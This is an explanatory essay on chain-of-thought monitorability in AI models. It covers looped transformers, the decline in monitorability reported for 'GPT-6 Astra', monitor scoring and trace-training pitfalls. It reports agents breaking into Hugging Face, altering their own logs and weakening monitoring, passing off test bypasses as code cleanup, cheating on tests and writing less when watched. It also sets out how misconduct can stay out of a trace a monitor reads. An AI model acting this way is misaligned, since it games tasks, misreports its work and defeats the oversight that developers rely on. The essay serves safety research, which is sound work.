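A language model consists of layers. Each layer transforms the lists of numbers that represent the text so far and passes them to the next, and the last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. The number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence before it writes a token. In a looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth, the numbers go through some of the layers several times before the model writes a token. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), compares the ordinary design to climbing a tall building once, and the looped one to going round a spiral staircase, where the same few steps can take you to the top.

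Looping a model's layers adds depth without adding parameters. The article cites a 2025 Google paper which found that a model with $k$ layers run $L$ times came close to an ordinary model with $k \times L$ layers on many reasoning tasks, so ten layers run three times would behave much like thirty. The article also describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that matched the results of one with 50 billion when it repeated its core layers often enough.

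Reusing layers matters for serial tasks, such as the hint that requires a model to multiply, add and find a remainder three times, each time starting from the previous result. A model with only enough layers for two rounds has to write down the second result before it can do the third. If it can run some of its layers again, it may finish the third round internally, without writing down any intermediate numbers.

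Two days before Astra came out, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the model used recurrent depth and that this design could make some or all of its reasoning invisible. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) warned that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers thought Astra reasoned less in visible text. It also pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report this kind of change.

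Pachocki replied that the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation and summary of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Pachocki wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. OpenAI attributes the increased difficulty of monitoring Astra to the model's greater intelligence rather than to its architecture.

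Raschka largely agrees. In the Chinese version of his article, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), he says the loops don't explain the shorter traces. In his view, a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than its sibling Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was less interpretable. That is a fair point about length, but AISI measured what Astra can do with no trace at all, and fewer mistakes in a trace can't explain an improvement there.

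The critics' more specific evidence comes from the perplexity analysis. OpenAI included Astra when fitting its line, and because an unusual point pulls a fitted line towards itself, Astra appears to follow the usual relationship between perplexity and silent ability. draganover refitted the line without Astra. Barlark reports that Astra then lay about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about 8 above on another. Both models could do far more silently than would be expected from their perplexity.

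So something other than perplexity probably contributed. It could be the loops, contamination or a change in later training, and the analysis doesn't show which. Pachocki's limit rules out Astra looping hundreds of times before each word, but it doesn't establish how much a modest increase in depth helps. The loops may also have lowered Astra's perplexity, in which case part of their effect would be counted as better prediction. OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace, so the disagreement is about how much they did in this model. Someone with access could settle it by training two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing what each can do without written reasoning.

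### What still needs a trace

Models have improved faster with written reasoning than without it, at least up to GPT-5.5. METR's time horizon for software tasks, where models may reason in writing, doubled every 182 days in the original estimate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time for 2025 at about 135 days. Ward and colleagues say the two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most gains since then have come from written reasoning.

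If the longest tasks a model can do with a trace keep doubling in length every 182 days, they will become four times as long each year. If those it can do without a trace keep doubling every 373 days, they will become about twice as long each year. The ratio between the two lengths would then roughly double each year, and a model working at the edge of its ability would depend on its trace more than ever. This is the best reason to think that traces will keep revealing long plans and calculations.

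The comparison sets software projects against a mixture of mostly short questions, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. It also predates Astra. If a tenfold rise on mathematics within a year is even partly real, models' ability to work without written reasoning has recently been growing faster than either trend.

The more basic limitation is that many important decisions aren't getting longer. Suppose a recruiter needs five minutes to assess a résumé properly, and a model's success follows the curve from the earlier example, with $b = 1$. Without a trace, the model would match a careful assessment 38% of the time at a horizon of three minutes, 58% at seven minutes and 83% at 25 minutes. Needing a trace to write a large program wouldn't stop the same model from assessing the applicant without one.

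A reasoning trace makes a judgment like this more accurate. As models become able to do longer tasks without written reasoning, the trace improves accuracy less, and a developer who wants faster or cheaper answers loses little accuracy by training the model to skip it.

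## What monitors can learn from reasoning traces

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a code editor or browser. It can write far more in a day than any person could check, so developers have a second model, the monitor, read the agent's reasoning trace and flag anything suspicious. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved.

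OpenAI already monitors its own agents in this way. In July 2026, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI has said that its trace monitor would probably have caught them but wasn't running at the time (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

### What a monitor needs from a trace

A monitor needs much less than a complete account of how the model reached its answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that does long multiplication without writing that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace isn't strictly faithful, but a monitor that can also work out 2 × 2 can easily follow it. Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, therefore care about faithfulness only where it affects what a monitor can detect.

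A monitor may need only one sentence of a trace to catch misconduct. If a coding agent can't make a program pass its tests and changes the tests instead, its trace may run to thousands of words and omit most of what shaped the code, but the monitor needs only the sentence in which the agent proposes to edit the test file. A longer trace gives the agent more chances to write such a sentence, just as repeated sampling gave a small model more chances to mention the professor. If each passage independently has a 5% chance of containing one, the chance of at least one is about 40% in 10 passages and 87% in 40. But a model that prefers a job applicant because of a name may have no chance of mentioning the name in any passage, and then 40 passages about the applicant's experience are no more revealing than 10.

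A monitor can also fail when the trace contains all the information it needs. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes security tasks on which a jury of language models performed poorly as a monitor, even though it had the reference answer. A human expert or a monitor with software tools might have done better. The paper therefore recommends that researchers name the monitor they used whenever they report a model's monitorability.

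### Three kinds of test and one score

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that introduced 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect from the trace that the change affected the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
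- **Outcome-property tests** use behaviour that researchers can verify independently, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor has to detect that behaviour.

OpenAI summarises a monitor's performance with a score called g-mean², which is the product of two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The score is the true positive rate (the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags) multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of honest runs that it doesn't flag). A monitor that flags 80 of 100 cheating runs and clears 90 of 100 honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags no runs also scores 0, even though it would be right 99% of the time if only 1% of runs involved cheating. Flagging runs by coin toss would score about 0.25, so a monitor that scores 0.3 is close to useless.

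The score doesn't show what share of a monitor's alarms will be false in practice, because that depends on how rare misconduct is. Suppose agents cheat in 10 of 10,000 runs. The monitor that scored 0.72 would catch 8 of them but also flag 999 honest runs. Fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms would be genuine, and someone would have to sort through them all.

Intervention tests are harder to score because researchers can estimate only the minimum share of answers that a hint changed and can't tell which answers those were. The monitor gets the maximum true-positive score if it flags at least that share.

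Chance can also make a useless hint look effective. OpenAI originally kept every question on which the hint seemed to make the target answer more common, but about half would pass that test even if the hint did nothing. Guan and colleagues now run each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. They use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and score the monitor on the rest. When they applied this method to an apparent fall in monitorability late in one training run, most of the questions no longer qualified. The intervention had largely stopped affecting the model, so the monitor had little to detect.

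### The gain over reading actions alone

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions and final outputs. Monitors also benefited more from extra time to reason when they could see the trace.

Models that wrote longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Developers can therefore choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a small model that reasons at length. The small model can be about as capable, and its trace will reveal more. However, it uses more computing power and may be slightly less capable, drawbacks that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The comparison is rough because OpenAI trained only one model of each size, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance.

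The clearest exception was Scruples, a test of whether monitors can detect sycophancy, where monitorability was very low. A model doesn't need to write out any reasoning to agree with a user, so the result fits the hint experiments, in which models often used a professor's opinion without mentioning it.

OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions about its answer, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The original trace stayed in the conversation, and the monitor read the new trace the model wrote before replying. This improved detection, particularly when the original trace was short, and asking repeatedly improved it further. A monitor that saw only the model's reply improved less. OpenAI concludes that models aren't forthcoming with users but reveal more in their traces. Young similarly found that words associated with a hint often appeared in the trace but not in the visible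 answer.

### The decline in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability across two large reinforcement learning runs, though it warned that much larger runs might cause one. Nine months later, it released GPT-6 Astra and reported a substantial fall in monitorability.

Monitors that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter traces, which often leave out the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote longer traces. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because of quirks in the tests, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra.

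Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol on two tests, even when its traces were as long as Sol's. One test, Patient Opinion, uses health questions, and the other concerns destructive actions. In both, the intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Researchers found the same kind of omission in the early hint experiments, though Astra can solve far harder problems than the models tested then.

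*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, points out that the decline was concentrated in tests where a model might have something to hide, and suggests that Astra avoids writing things that someone could hold against it. The health results don't fit this explanation well, because Astra's final answers cited the intervention more often than Sol's did. A model that was concealing the influence would have little reason to tell the user about it. The intervention may have influenced Astra's answer without any written working, so Astra had no need to mention it until it explained the answer.

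The coding results are more worrying. When Astra bypassed a constraint in a task that was impossible to solve honestly, it often described the workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily deliberate but is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning. A monitor that relies on a model to admit cheating will miss more of it when the model describes its workarounds as Astra did.

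Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported the research behind AISI's December warning about monitorability and found that some of the decline in monitorability had come faster than AISI expected. According to the Chinese technology news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), Astra's limit on mathematics without written reasoning is about 40 minutes, up from AISI's earlier estimate of 30. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was at most six minutes. Recent models are also better at controlling what they write in their traces when asked to, but they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models control their traces in ordinary use.

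When researchers told models to avoid detection, the newest models succeeded more often than earlier ones, but rarely on tasks that needed long or complex work.

Models also increasingly recognise tests, which makes the results harder to interpret. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. A developer that measures monitorability without mentioning the monitor may therefore overestimate how much traces will reveal once users and models know the monitor exists.

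Google DeepMind says that Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it describes Argon's traces as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Outsiders can't easily check this or compare Argon with Astra, because developers mostly use private tests. Davies and Bearman propose that developers report on five things: whether outsiders can see the raw traces and check the model's basic design, how readable the traces are, how faithful they are, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much reading the traces improves monitoring over reading actions alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each reported some of these. Together they have covered all five, but none of them has done so alone.

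Traces still reveal serious misconduct. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own activity logs and weaken monitoring of internal work, and 凤凰网科技 says their reasoning remained transparent when they did. AISI also considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

### Whether a dangerous plan has to be written down

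The main argument for relying on traces is that a model can't carry out a dangerous plan without writing it down. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives two reasons for optimism: transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggle to suppress information even when told to. The argument from necessity has four steps:

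1. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token.
2. A task that needs more computation than this has to pass through the trace.
3. Seriously harmful plans, such as a long campaign of sabotage, need more.
4. A monitor that reads the trace can therefore detect the plan.

There is good evidence that models have to write out long computations in the trace. In METR's tests, models that needed written working to decode a hint almost always showed the decoding. It is also plausible that a long sabotage campaign takes more computation than a model can do without a trace, although that limit is rising.

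The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises, because a plan to misbehave includes both the decision and the work of carrying it out. The work may take hours, while the decision takes a moment. If the work looks like part of the agent's job, the monitor can read every step of it and still not learn that the agent decided to misbehave.

An agent might spend six hours testing whether a new model is safe to release while leaning towards approving it. The agent looks for a fault in each test the model fails, and sometimes finds one, but doesn't check the tests the model passes. The agent couldn't do this work without a trace, and every line in the trace may be accurate. Yet its report is too favourable because it questioned only the failures. The agent never needed to write "I want this model to pass", and it may have had no explicit plan to write down.

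*Astra is hard to monitor* makes a similar objection to OpenAI's suggestion that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks it can do without a trace. The commentary argues that a task may require a trace without requiring anything incriminating to be written in it. It gives the example of a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can still use the notebook to record train times and the price of eggs, as long as it never mentions the revolution.

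The thyroid study suggests that a trace can omit a factor behind a decision without any intention to hide it. The model needed its trace to reach a diagnosis, but the trace hardly ever mentioned the patient's sex as a factor.

The argument from necessity depends on how much reasoning the misconduct needs beyond what the assigned job needs. An agent that has to work out how to get past a lock it isn't authorised to open will need to write things that don't belong in its task. The more such steps the plan contains, the harder it is to give each one an innocent purpose, and the actions themselves may also look suspicious. An agent that only has to favour one supplier, approve one faulty piece of code or overlook one failed test needs little or no extra reasoning, and its action looks like any other approval. The argument is therefore much stronger for elaborate schemes than for small acts of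 misconduct, even though an agent that makes thousands of decisions could do considerable damage through small acts.

### Matching the check to the task

Because traces reveal different things about different tasks, nobody should check all of them in the same way.

| Task | What the trace usually shows | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Long calculations, proofs and programs | The steps, including mistakes | Read the trace and verify the steps |
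| Hiring, grading, lending and similar judgments | Relevant facts, but often not what tipped the balance | Rerun the case with one factor changed |
| Long work with tools | The steps, and sometimes the intention | Read the trace and the actions together |
| Choices within long work, such as which results to double-check | The choice, but often not the reason for it | Rerun from that point with a different result |

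Checking a judgment by rerunning it takes more than one extra run. Suppose a model passes an essay in 14 of 20 runs under one student's name and in 8 of 20 under another's. The difference is 30 percentage points, but the 95% interval is roughly 1 to 59 points, so the name may have made hardly any difference. With 200 runs under each name and the same pass rates, the interval would be about 21 to 39 points. A school checking whether the model is fair in general would do better to spread those runs over many essays, since a bias that appears with one essay might not appear with others.

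Reruns detect only the factors that someone thinks to change, and the change must not alter anything else that could matter. They work best for frequent behavior, such as treating one group of applicants slightly worse across thousands of cases. If a model approves faulty code only in one unusual situation, a test may never include that situation. For rare misconduct, checking the result itself is usually more practical, for example by having someone else review the code.

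Reading the trace can still help with judgments. If a model writes that it is marking an applicant down for her age, the employer learns something important without rerunning the model. Traces can also suggest what to test. In one, Claude doubted that a janitor could earn $156,564, so a monitor could test whether it would doubt every such applicant. But a trace that doesn't mention age is not evidence that age had no effect.

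Monitors should have the reasoning trace as well as the answer, because models often mention an influence only in the trace. A summary of the trace may not be enough. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks when AISI tested Astra through the interface that ordinary users have. AISI warned that this could undermine any monitoring that depends on summaries. The answer is worth reading too, because Astra's answers to the health questions sometimes cited an influence that its trace had left out.

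### Training models to write better traces

If traces omit important factors, developers could try to train models to include them. But training on the content of traces can change their wording without changing the model's behaviour.

Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its trace proposes to edit the tests. The model can avoid the penalty by leaving the tests alone or by no longer mentioning that it edits them. If editing the tests still earns the reward for passing them, the model earns more reward by not mentioning the edits. The developer would see fewer bad traces, but the monitor would no longer have the line it needed to detect the edits. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in traces encourages models to hide bad intentions rather than change what they do. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong training pressure directly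 to traces.

Some training pressure on traces is indirect. Limits on the length of a trace reward models for writing less. Even if nobody grades the trace, a model may find it easier to reach a rewarded answer if it avoids lines of thought that tend to lead to a penalised one. Korbak lists four threats to monitoring: direct training pressure, indirect training pressure, traces that drift away from readable English, and designs that move reasoning out of the text.

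Rewarding a model whenever it says a hint influenced its answer can teach it to say so about every hint, including those that had no effect. A monitor that believed these statements would flag every case and score zero, because it could not tell which hints mattered. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the statement is true. Researchers can check this for hints they planted, but seldom for influences that arise in ordinary use.

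Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tried two ways of training models to write more informative traces. One rewards the model when a monitor that reads its trace correctly judges some property of its output, such as whether its code cheats on the tests. This requires someone to know the right verdict. The other needs no verdicts. It rewards traces that carry information about the output beyond what the prompt already provides, a quantity that can be written as

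$$I(C; A \mid P)$$

with $P$, $C$ and $A$ again standing for the prompt, trace and answer. Both methods made monitors more accurate.

But a trace can help predict an output without revealing what caused it. The trace about the two chair suppliers would do well on this measure because its totals predict the choice, even though it never mentions the buyer's brother. This kind of training should therefore help more when the output is itself misconduct, such as code that cheats, than when bias decides between two reasonable options.

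Training models on cases where the cause is known looks more promising for such choices. Li, Guo and colleagues trained a model, with considerable success, to predict whether a hint had changed its answer. But they asked the model directly about a hint that was visible in the prompt. Nobody has yet shown that such training would lead a model to mention in its trace, without being asked, an influence that no one had planted.

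Asking a model for a more open trace may not work either. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be more monitorable on a set of coding tasks, monitors caught no more of its cheating than before.

Developers can also preserve monitorability without training on the content of traces, for example by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer, or by measuring monitorability throughout training and changing course when it falls. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends making monitorability a key metric in development and deployment decisions. But a company that measures monitorability may not act on the result. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI disclosed the decline in Astra's monitorability, attracted considerable criticism for it and released the model anyway.
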